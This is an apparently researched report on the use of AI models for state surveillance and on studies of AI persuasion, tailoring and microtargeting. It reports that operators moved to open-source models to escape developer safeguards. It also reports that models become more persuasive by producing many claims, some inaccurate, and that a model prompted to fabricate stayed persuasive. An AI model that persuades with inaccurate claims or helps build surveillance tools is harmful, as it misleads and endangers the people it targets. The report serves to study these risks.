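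| Uyghurs in Syria | Contractor for Chinese state security | Low | Attempts at recruitment; no result reported |
| Iranian units | Paramilitary domestic security bodies | High | Other operators used the tools; no report of what happened to the 39 account holders |
| Ten citizens named for "control" | Police academy student linked to a cyber police unit | – | No action against the ten reported |
| Sensitivity scoring | Contractor for Chinese government clients | Medium | Regular briefings for officials; no enforcement reported |
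| Malian surveillance platform | Consultant working with state intelligence | – | Deployed, and unaffected by the ban |

The low rating in the Uyghur case applies only to whether a contractor or a state agency did the work. Anthropic states without a similar caution that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government.

Anthropic is reporting on its own product, so it has an interest in appearing vigilant, and outsiders cannot read the conversations behind its findings. But it also admits to embarrassing failures, such as the 10 names and a Chinese case in which Claude complied over many sessions, and those admissions are easier to believe than its claims of success. The company chose what it considered its most notable and novel cases, so they don't indicate how common such surveillance is. It can see what an operator typed and what Claude returned, but usually not what a client did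 with the result.

Anthropic cannot see surveillance that runs on other models. In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to design and write much of Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice traffic, recognises people's voices across different SIM cards and infers secret meetings. It can also write a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that component. A model on the intelligence service's own computers writes the dossiers, and Claude did not read any of the intercepted material. Anthropic's ban on the consultant therefore stopped the development work but not the platform. Klein told Sabin that other operators had also moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards made their work too difficult.

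Independent evidence supports parts of this account. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, found a 93-page S2T brochure among more than 500,000 leaked documents from the Colombian military. Rueckert reports that the brochure advertised software that could map opinions about a person or subject, identify new targets from a "database of known activists", and run fake accounts that befriended people and sent them links to malware. These features closely match the classifier and the stock of fake accounts that Anthropic found three years later. The brochure is proof that S2T was marketing such a product, but not of who was using Claude in 2026. S2T did not answer the journalists' requests for comment.

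OpenAI has seen similar customers. In February 2025 it identified a China-linked operation that claimed to send Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in the West, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). The operators had used OpenAI's models to debug code and write sales descriptions for their monitoring tool. Later that year OpenAI banned a user who wanted help with promotional materials and project plans for a social media "listening" tool, supposedly for a government client. IT Brew (2025) reports that OpenAI found users in these cases had asked for designs and marketing text but had not put any monitoring into practice. OpenAI's evidence is therefore stronger for demand than for actual use. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI says that operators may use different models at different stages of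 their work, so even a careful developer may see only part of an operation.

Research on China's own models has similar findings. *The party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), includes a chapter on the surveillance of ethnic minorities. The Chinese government funds researchers to build language models for Uyghur and Tibetan with the explicit aim of monitoring what people say online, in China and abroad, according to *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, an article about the study in The Strategist. The Human Rights Foundation, which worked with ASPI on the study, says these models strengthen the state's ability to monitor audio and video as well as text. Anthropic's cases involve mostly text, so they provide little evidence about how well security services can use models to select people from recordings or pictures.

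### Choosing advertisements from conversations

Advertising companies now analyze the meaning of conversations too, but they do so openly and to choose advertisements. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's typed and spoken exchanges with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements it shows them. Someone who talks to the assistant about hiking might see advertisements for boots. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT that would match the subject of the conversation, and said it would keep conversations private from advertisers.

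An advertiser in such a system pays to reach people interested in hiking and does not need to know who they are, but a security service wants to identify individuals. The companies also set limits on sensitive subjects. Meta said it would not choose advertisements based on what people told the assistant about their religion, politics, health or ethnic origin. Political leaning, by contrast, was one of the main things the S2T-linked platform was meant to establish.

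These limits restrict how a company uses a conversation, but others may still learn something from the results. Chen and colleagues found that a model could infer some traits from the Facebook advertisements a person saw, though often inaccurately. Advertising data can also reach surveillance firms. In its brochure, S2T offered clients large advertising databases for tracking targets, and Rueckert explains that an agency could combine phone app data with housing registries or location records to follow a person's movements more precisely.

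## Does tailoring a message to its reader make it more persuasive?

On average, tailoring makes a message slightly more persuasive at best. In conversations between AI models and people in the UK, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model information about the person raised its effect on agreement from 8.5 to about 8.9 percentage points. Some earlier experiments that matched advertisements to people's personalities reported clearer benefits, but most of them compared a matched advertisement with a mismatched one. A campaign deciding whether to tailor needs to compare tailored messages with the best single message it could send to everyone.

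### How much tailoring can gain

The gain from tailoring is the weighted sum of each group's best effect, minus the effect of the best single message. If *w*<sub>g</sub> is group *g*'s share of the audience and *e*(*g*, *m*) is the effect of message *m* on that group, then

gain = Σ<sub>g</sub> *w*<sub>g</sub> max<sub>m</sub> *e*(*g*, *m*) − max<sub>m</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> *w*<sub>g</sub> *e*(*g*, *m*)

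Suppose an audience consists of two equal groups. Message A moves the first group 4 points and the second group 2 points. Message B moves them 2 and 3 points. A alone averages 3 points and B alone averages 2.5, so A is the better single message. Sending A to the first group and B to the second averages 3.5 points, 0.5 more than sending A to everyone.

Tailoring helps only if the groups respond best to different messages. If B moved the second group by just 1 point, A would be the better message for both groups, so tailoring would add nothing, even though the first group responds to A twice as strongly as the second does.

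Putting people in the wrong group reduces the gain from tailoring. If a campaign misclassifies a share *q* of each group, the average effect falls to 4 − 2*q* in the first group and 3 − *q* in the second. The overall average is 3.5 − 1.5*q*, and the gain is 0.5 − 1.5*q*. The gain falls to 0.2 if 20% of people are misclassified and to zero if a third are. Above that rate, the campaign would do better to send everyone A. Such error rates are realistic. The model that Chen and colleagues used to infer traits from Facebook advertisements identified gender correctly for 75% of people, and a 25% error rate would leave a gain of only 0.125 here.

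A comparison with mismatched messages exaggerates the benefit of tailoring. With the same numbers, if each group received the other group's message, the average effect would be 2 points. An experiment comparing matched with mismatched messages would therefore find a difference of 1.5 points, three times what the campaign gains by tailoring its messages instead of sending everyone A.

### The dispute up to 2024

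According to *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, supporters of tailoring argue that a message seems more relevant when it fits a reader's lasting traits, and that this fit prompts the reader to relate it to themselves. For example, an extravert and an introvert may want the same phone for different reasons. The best-known evidence from before language models is a 2017 field experiment on Facebook by Sandra Matz and colleagues. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that the experiment involved more than 3.5 million people and found that advertisements matched to personality changed what people bought.

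Software could already estimate personality from online behaviour, but people still had to write each version of a message. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 could write them instead. Their prompts were as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Across seven experiments with 1,788 participants, 30 of the 33 effects they measured went in the expected direction, and 20 were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. Matching the message to the reader's personality worked most consistently for extraversion and openness to experience (a taste for new ideas and activities), but did not work for agreeableness.

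Most of these experiments had no untailored message, but the last one did. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for 297 people whose personalities the researchers had measured months earlier. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a generic one. They also said they would pay $117 more, on a slider that went up to $2,000. For a pair of sneakers, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Matz and colleagues suggest that this may be because there is more to personalise about a trip than about a shoe. They acknowledge that, across their work as a whole, they could not tell whether matching made messages more persuasive or mismatching made them less so.

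In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), British participants rated how persuasive they found ten political advertisements from Facebook, and gave higher ratings to those that suited their own level of openness. When ChatGPT rewrote advertisements to suit more or less open readers, the matching effect remained but was less than half as strong. With GPT-3, the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

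Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter in close elections. They calculate that replacing a typically mismatched advertisement with a perfectly matched one would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people. But they count people as persuaded if their rating of an advertisement crosses the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale, and those people may not have changed their views or their votes. Because the baseline is a typically mismatched advertisement, the figure also does not measure what a campaign would gain over its best single advertisement.

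The main evidence against tailoring came from Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote 200-word arguments, each for one of four political positions. Some arguments used one to nine of the reader's attributes, some used attributes the reader did not have, and some used no personal information. A control group answered the questions about the issue without reading an argument.

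Untailored messages moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points, correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance, but on two of the four issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the untailored message was significantly more persuasive. Giving GPT-4 more attributes made no detectable difference. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Margetts said the research had gone some way towards challenging "grand claims" by technology leaders about microtargeting (tailoring messages to individuals or small groups).

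Tailoring can do worse than a generic message because it relies on predictions of which message works best for whom, and those predictions can be wrong. The formula never gives a negative gain because it assumes the campaign knows every effect and so could always send everyone the best single message. GPT-4, by contrast, wrote new messages based on predictions of what would appeal to each reader. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that these messages may have been based on wrong assumptions about what particular groups believe, or on stereotypes of them. They also suggest that the best arguments on these issues may have depended little on the reader.

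Teeny and Matz objected that GPT-4 had barely personalised the messages, and that "simple sociodemographics" reveal less about a person than psychological traits do. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accepted that the personalisation was slight, but answered that attributes such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have these data but not personality scores. They also pointed out that they had measured changes in attitude, which several of the studies cited against them had not. Hackenburg and Margetts still expected that better models or other methods might produce a benefit, so the two sides disagreed less than this exchange suggests.

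In an earlier study, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) found that tailoring can work when a campaign has test results to guide it. They first tested messages in surveys to learn which ones persuaded whom. On immigration, messages chosen to fit people's characteristics were more than twice as persuasive as the single best message, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. But the advantage depended on the issue, and MIT News reports that targeting on several attributes worked no better than targeting on one.

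### Tests since 2025

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of personalisation in their 2025 experiments. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial rating of the issue and written explanation of that rating. In the second, they also trained models on data that included these answers and nine demographic and political facts about each participant. In the third, they used all this information to train a separate model to pick the most persuasive of several replies. Together, these methods added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 percentage point in any experiment.

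The first method comes close to tailoring by semantic content, because the model had the person's own reasons, but the gain was still small. One likely reason is that people reveal their views as they talk, so a model without advance information can also adapt its arguments. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of knowing about someone beforehand, and tailoring during the conversation may have a larger effect.

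Tailoring seemed to have a much larger effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with it after the debate were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Having the facts did not detectably help human debaters.

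The 81.2% combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of tailoring. The ratio is 1.812 ÷ 1.219, or about 1.49, so tailoring raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error and withdrew that claim. The margin of error runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. With only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, the experiment was too small to show whether tailoring did nothing or doubled the odds.

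*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage from tailoring. In two studies on controversial American issues, messages a model customised to the reader were about as persuasive as a generic one.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two advertising experiments. In the first, already published in 2024, 400 people saw one-line phone advertisements that GPT-3.5 or human writers had aimed at readers high in openness or in neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety. Readers high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5 after seeing GPT-3.5's openness advertisement, against 3.69 for other readers. Readers high in neuroticism gave the advertisement aimed at them a lower score than other readers did (3.77 against 4.15), although this difference could be due to chance.

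This design compares different people reading the same advertisement, so it cannot separate the effect of tailoring from a general liking for new gadgets. Readers high in openness might have given any phone advertisement a higher score. In the second experiment, 800 people chose between untailored advertisements made by AI and by humans, and 59.1% preferred the AI version. Preferences hardly varied with age or gender. The two results do not show whether tailored or untailored AI advertisements work better, because the second experiment used newer models and gave each advertisement its own picture, while all the advertisements in the first shared one.

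In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed each participant six short social media posts for cancer charities and let them divide a real ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set had one generic post, one tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to somebody very different.

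In the first experiment, with 658 participants, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the ten-cent bonus and generic ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Because the six posts competed for the same bonus, some of the extra money may have come from other charities, so the gain could be smaller for a charity whose appeal appears alone.

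It is also unclear whether the model's tailoring caused the gain. The researchers used the same AI posts in both experiments and changed only the human ones, asking ordinary Americans to write for people like themselves, so better tailoring by GPT-4.5 cannot explain why a gain appeared in the second. The analysis found no significant difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring helped, but the analysis may have been too small to detect one.

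### Why the results differ

| Study | Tailored to | Compared with | Outcome | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | One personality trait | Generic advertisement | Ratings, stated price | Gain for a trip, none detected for sneakers |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Less well-matched advertisements | Ratings | Small gain |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine personal facts | Generic message | Attitude | None detected |
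| Hackenburg and colleagues | Stated views, sometimes with personal facts | Untailored conversation | Attitude | +0.43 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six personal facts | Untailored debate | Attitude | +48.7% in odds, not significant |
| Meguellati and colleagues, first experiment | Openness or neuroticism | Same advertisement, other readers | Ratings, intention to buy | Gain for openness only |
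| Caffier and colleagues | Four personal facts | Generic and wrongly tailored posts | Small donations | None detected, then 2.6% of the bonus |

Much of the disagreement comes from what studies compare tailored messages with. Caffier and colleagues compared them with both generic and wrongly tailored messages. In their second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts 4.93 on a seven-point persuasiveness scale, its generic posts 4.94 and its wrongly tailored posts 4.55. Without the generic posts, the researchers would have found a benefit of 0.38 points from matching. The comparison with generic posts shows that correct tailoring gained nothing on this measure and that wrong tailoring made posts less persuasive. A campaign that misjudged its readers would therefore have done worse than one that did not tailor at all, although the wrongly tailored posts in this experiment were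 wrong about almost every trait at once, which is worse than a typical error.

The choice of traits probably matters too, but no experiment in the table compares personality with demographic facts while keeping other conditions equal. The traits that worked best in advertising, openness and extraversion, are obviously connected with travel and new gadgets. It is less clear how to tailor an argument for sanctions on China to extraverts.

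Some measures of persuasion are easier to shift than others. In one experiment by Matz and colleagues, people rated a matched message as more effective, but matching had no detectable effect on what they said they would pay or donate. People can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds or spending anything, so higher ratings are weaker evidence than changes in attitudes or spending.

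A campaign may gain more by improving the message it sends to everyone than by tailoring it to each reader. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that campaigners find it hard to set aside their own reaction to an advertisement when they judge how it will affect people unlike them. They therefore probably lose a good deal of persuasive effect when choosing which advertisements to run. Testing several messages on a random sample avoids this mistake and requires no personal data about the eventual readers.

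### Selection can pay when tailoring does not

Selection can help a campaign even if the same message is best for everybody, as long as some people respond more than others and the campaign cannot reach them all. Suppose the campaign in the earlier example can reach only half its audience. If it sends message A to a random half, the average effect is 3 points per person. If it sends A only to the first group, the average is 4. This 1-point gain is twice the gain from tailoring, although every recipient gets the same text.

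Selection also withstands errors better. If 20% of the people on the list belong to the second group, the average effect is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 points, which is still 0.6 points more than with a random list. The table shows the gain per person reached.

| Share misclassified | Gain from tailoring | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| One third | 0 | 0.33 |
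| Half | −0.25 | 0 |

If reaching people were free, the campaign would do best to send A to both groups, and selection would add nothing. Language models have made text very cheap to write, but a campaign still has to pay for advertising space or canvassers.

There is some evidence that average effects can conceal differences between groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no effect on average but did affect particular subgroups. Such findings need careful interpretation, because researchers who examine many subgroups will find some apparent effects by chance. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* (Madsen and Pilditch, 2018) describes a computer simulation in which campaigns could benefit from addressing voters who already viewed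 the candidate favourably. The model assumes that people are more easily persuaded by a candidate they find credible, so the result depends on that assumption and does not show how large the benefit would be in a real election.

The people whom a message will change are hard to find, and they may not be those who look most promising. In the experiments by Matz and colleagues, extraverts were willing to pay more for an iPhone whichever advertisement they saw, and liberals were willing to give more to politicians who supported climate action. Participants who were more religious gave more to the charities in both experiments by Caffier and colleagues. These results don't show that a message had a larger effect on these people, since they might have been willing to pay or give more without it.

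Suppose people in one group give $8 on average without an appeal and $9 with one, while people in another give $2 without an appeal and $5 with one. The first group gives more, but the appeal raises three times as much extra money per person in the second. A campaign can discover this only by withholding the appeal from a random part of each group and comparing the results. People's posts may offer a shortcut, since "still can't decide how to vote" is more direct evidence of an open mind than the writer's age or party. None of the experiments described above chose people by what they had posted.

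## How persuasive are models in conversation, and why?

In text conversations, the best current models change people's stated views more than any group of human persuaders recently tested against them. In UK experiments, talking with a model for about 15 minutes raised people's agreement with a political position by roughly 13 points out of 100. Most of that effect disappears within months. The models seem to be more persuasive mainly because they can put more information into a conversation, and that information does not have to be true to persuade people.

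### The 2025 experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues published their three experiments in *Science* in December 2025. They report 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 individuals. Each participant discussed a political position by text with one of 19 models for two to ten turns, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. The 707 positions covered subjects such as healthcare, housing and immigration, and were balanced between left and right.

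Conversations were more persuasive than written messages. A 200-word argument by GPT-4.5 shifted readers' views by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted views by 3.6 points more. Larger models were also more persuasive. Among open models that the researchers trained in the same way, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to build the model was associated with an extra 1.83 points of persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points although they were thought to be the same size. The likely cause is post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after its initial training.

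### Training a model to persuade

The researchers tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, here 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. This added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

The other method uses a reward model, a second model that scores replies. The researchers made it by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would shift. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

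A simple formula shows when this helps. Suppose the effects of the candidate replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's scores correlate with the true effects at ρ. Picking the top-scoring of *k* candidates then improves the average reply by

gain = ρ × σ × *m*<sub>k</sub>

where *m*<sub>k</sub> is the expected highest value among *k* random draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. Writing 20 candidates instead of 12 therefore increases the gain by only 15%. A model that writes 12 nearly identical replies has a small σ and gains little, however good the reward model is. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is why the method added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point effect of the open models but only 0.63 points to the 9.8-point effect of the commercial ones.

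Those gains amount to 32% and 6%, so the researchers' maximum of 51% for post-training is a best case. The 51% seems to refer to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, according to an earlier version of the paper by Hackenburg and colleagues. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This may be the most important training result for misuse, because people can run a small open model on their own computers, where a developer's safeguards do not apply.

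### Why the researchers credit information

The researchers also gave each model one of eight prompts, chosen at random. A basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, produced an effect of 8.34 points. A prompt that told it to supply facts and evidence produced 10.60 points, or 27% more. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Two well-known techniques did worse than the basic prompt: appealing to the person's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first asks about the other person's views and listens.

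To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. It found 466,769, and its counts correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (0.87). Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

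The number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness, however. The open models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation when the reward model picked their replies. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 points, less than a sixth of the 2.32-point gain from this method. The reward model must mostly have picked replies that were more persuasive for some other reason.

### The cost in accuracy

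A model with web search then checked the claims, and its ratings also agreed well with those of human fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt, GPT-4o (March 2025) | Higher | 62%, against 78% with other prompts |
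| Information prompt, GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | Higher | 72%, against 82% with other prompts |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points | 12.5 points lower |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 points | 2.2 points lower |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | No clear change | 4.9 points higher |

The number of inaccurate claims rose more than the percentages suggest. Ten claims at 78% accuracy include about two inaccurate ones, while 25 claims at 62% include nine or ten. The information prompt therefore roughly doubled the accurate claims and at least quadrupled the inaccurate ones. A plausible reason is that a model runs short of well-supported points and adds weaker ones, but the experiments did not test this.

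The researchers also estimated that an operator combining the most effective model, prompt and training could achieve an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

### AI against expert persuaders

If volume matters this much, even a very skilled person should struggle to match a model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a person or a model. In the three experiments on attitudes, the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the information prompt. All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen online workers competed for prizes of up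 to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

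The models' average effect was about 12.9 points, while the highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves. All of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

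The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1 point, which could be due to chance. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after.

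The design gave the AI an advantage because human persuaders could not copy and paste, or type while waiting for a reply. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, but a real campaigner could paste in prepared paragraphs. The results therefore show how models compare with people who compose every message on the spot.

### Slowing the AI to human speed

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether these differences explained the gap, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and kept its messages to the debaters' length.

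The delay was easy to impose, but models only loosely follow instructions about length. The researchers therefore changed the requested length every day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the conversations already collected, the next day's target is

(*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose the debaters average 54 words, and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. The new target for the remaining 60% is (54 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 50 words, which would bring its overall average to 54.

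The slowed AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7) and 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI. Conversations with the two versions were almost the same length (6.4 and 6.5 turns), so longer conversations do not explain the unrestricted AI's advantage.

The restriction cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. On a 100-point scale, people rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much, and they found it more human. This pattern suggests that the AI became less persuasive mainly because it gave people less information.

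The test clearly shows that speed and length together produced the AI's lead over these experts, but it shows less clearly that the number of claims did. Longer messages also leave room for explanation and examples, although the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, an estimate based on their reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%. The slowed AI was equally persuasive but made more than twice as many claims. People may choose their claims better, or persuade partly by other means.

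### From attitudes to donations

Information may be less useful for getting people to act than for changing their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the approaches people reported learning more from also changed their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but there was no such link with signing petitions (−0.16). The prompt to give information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

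For their last experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore told Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children by talking about what a donation achieves. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023 also tried to persuade people to give. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

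This result does not show that facts caused the donations, because participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, including emotional appeals and getting people to plan their gift. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The canvassers could only use text, and might do better in person.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

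A companion study in *Nature*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested models during real election campaigns. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters' ratings of the candidates 3.9 points towards her, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. The researchers estimated that this was about four times the effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. They also tested more than 1,500 voters before Canada's 2025 federal election and more than 2,100 before Poland's presidential election. Ratings in those two countries moved by about ten points on average, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

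When the researchers stopped the model from using facts and data, its effect in Canada fell by more than half. This supports the explanation that models persuade by providing information, but Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that a model that must avoid facts may also argue worse in general. They also note that the comparison with advertising relies on earlier experiments with different participants.

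Chen, Kalla and Le made a more direct comparison in August 2025. They randomly assigned some Americans to watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of lower college fees for illegal immigrants, and others to discuss the policy with one of four models. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the conversations by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the models gained 13.6 points against an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The advertisement's figure comes from an earlier study because a technical fault left the new participants with a blank screen. A typical chatbot also wrote 614 words, which take several times as long to read as a short video takes to watch. The study therefore compares two formats that a campaign might choose between, not arguments of equal length.

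In this study, telling models to use information did not make them more persuasive on average. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points and, in a second experiment, GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0, while Claude and Grok models were slightly more persuasive with it. A model also rated 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Attitude change was unrelated to how prominently a chatbot cited sources and figures. It was most strongly linked to suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, but a chatbot may make such suggestions mainly to people it has already persuaded.

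These findings show that an instruction to be factual does not reliably make every model more persuasive. They provide less evidence about the number of claims, which Chen, Kalla and Le did not count. Newer models may also make many claims without special instructions, in which case the information prompt would add less. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments.

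### Why older studies found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

Hölbling and colleagues' search ended in May 2025, and 5 of the 12 comparisons they analysed used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven tested a single written message. If models are more persuasive than people because they supply more information per minute, single messages should show little difference, because a human author has time to include as many claims as the model does. After adjusting for the model and the topic, Hölbling and colleagues found that AI did about half a standard deviation worse against humans in single messages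 than in conversations. But that analysis estimated five factors from 12 results, so it is weak evidence.

Better models probably contributed too. An earlier study by Chen, Kalla, Le and others compared a Claude model with campaign advertisements in a very similar setting and found no significant difference. Both studies used conversations, so the conversational format cannot explain why the newer models did better.

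Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, found that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message, although their studies were much smaller than the *Science* experiments. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a model faced human experts in Oxford-style debates and won 51.2% of the time, ranking 6th of 21 debaters. Raters scored it higher than the humans for clarity and confidence but similar to them for convincingness and evidence. This suggests that a model's individual arguments may be no better than an expert's, and that it does better in conversation because it can produce so many arguments.

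### Does the information have to be true?

The number of claims a model makes seems to matter more for persuasion than whether they are true. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a mild test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In their broader analysis, making more inaccurate claims did not increase persuasion once they allowed for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", co-author David Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

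But false claims do not seem to be less persuasive either. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If people had discounted the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims also made participants feel they had learned something as much as accurate claims did.

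In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment in which a model argued against conspiracy theories, people who changed their minds mostly credited its facts, evidence and logic. They may well have responded to what looked like evidence, but their explanations don't show that it was accurate, because most people cannot check a stream of claims while chatting.

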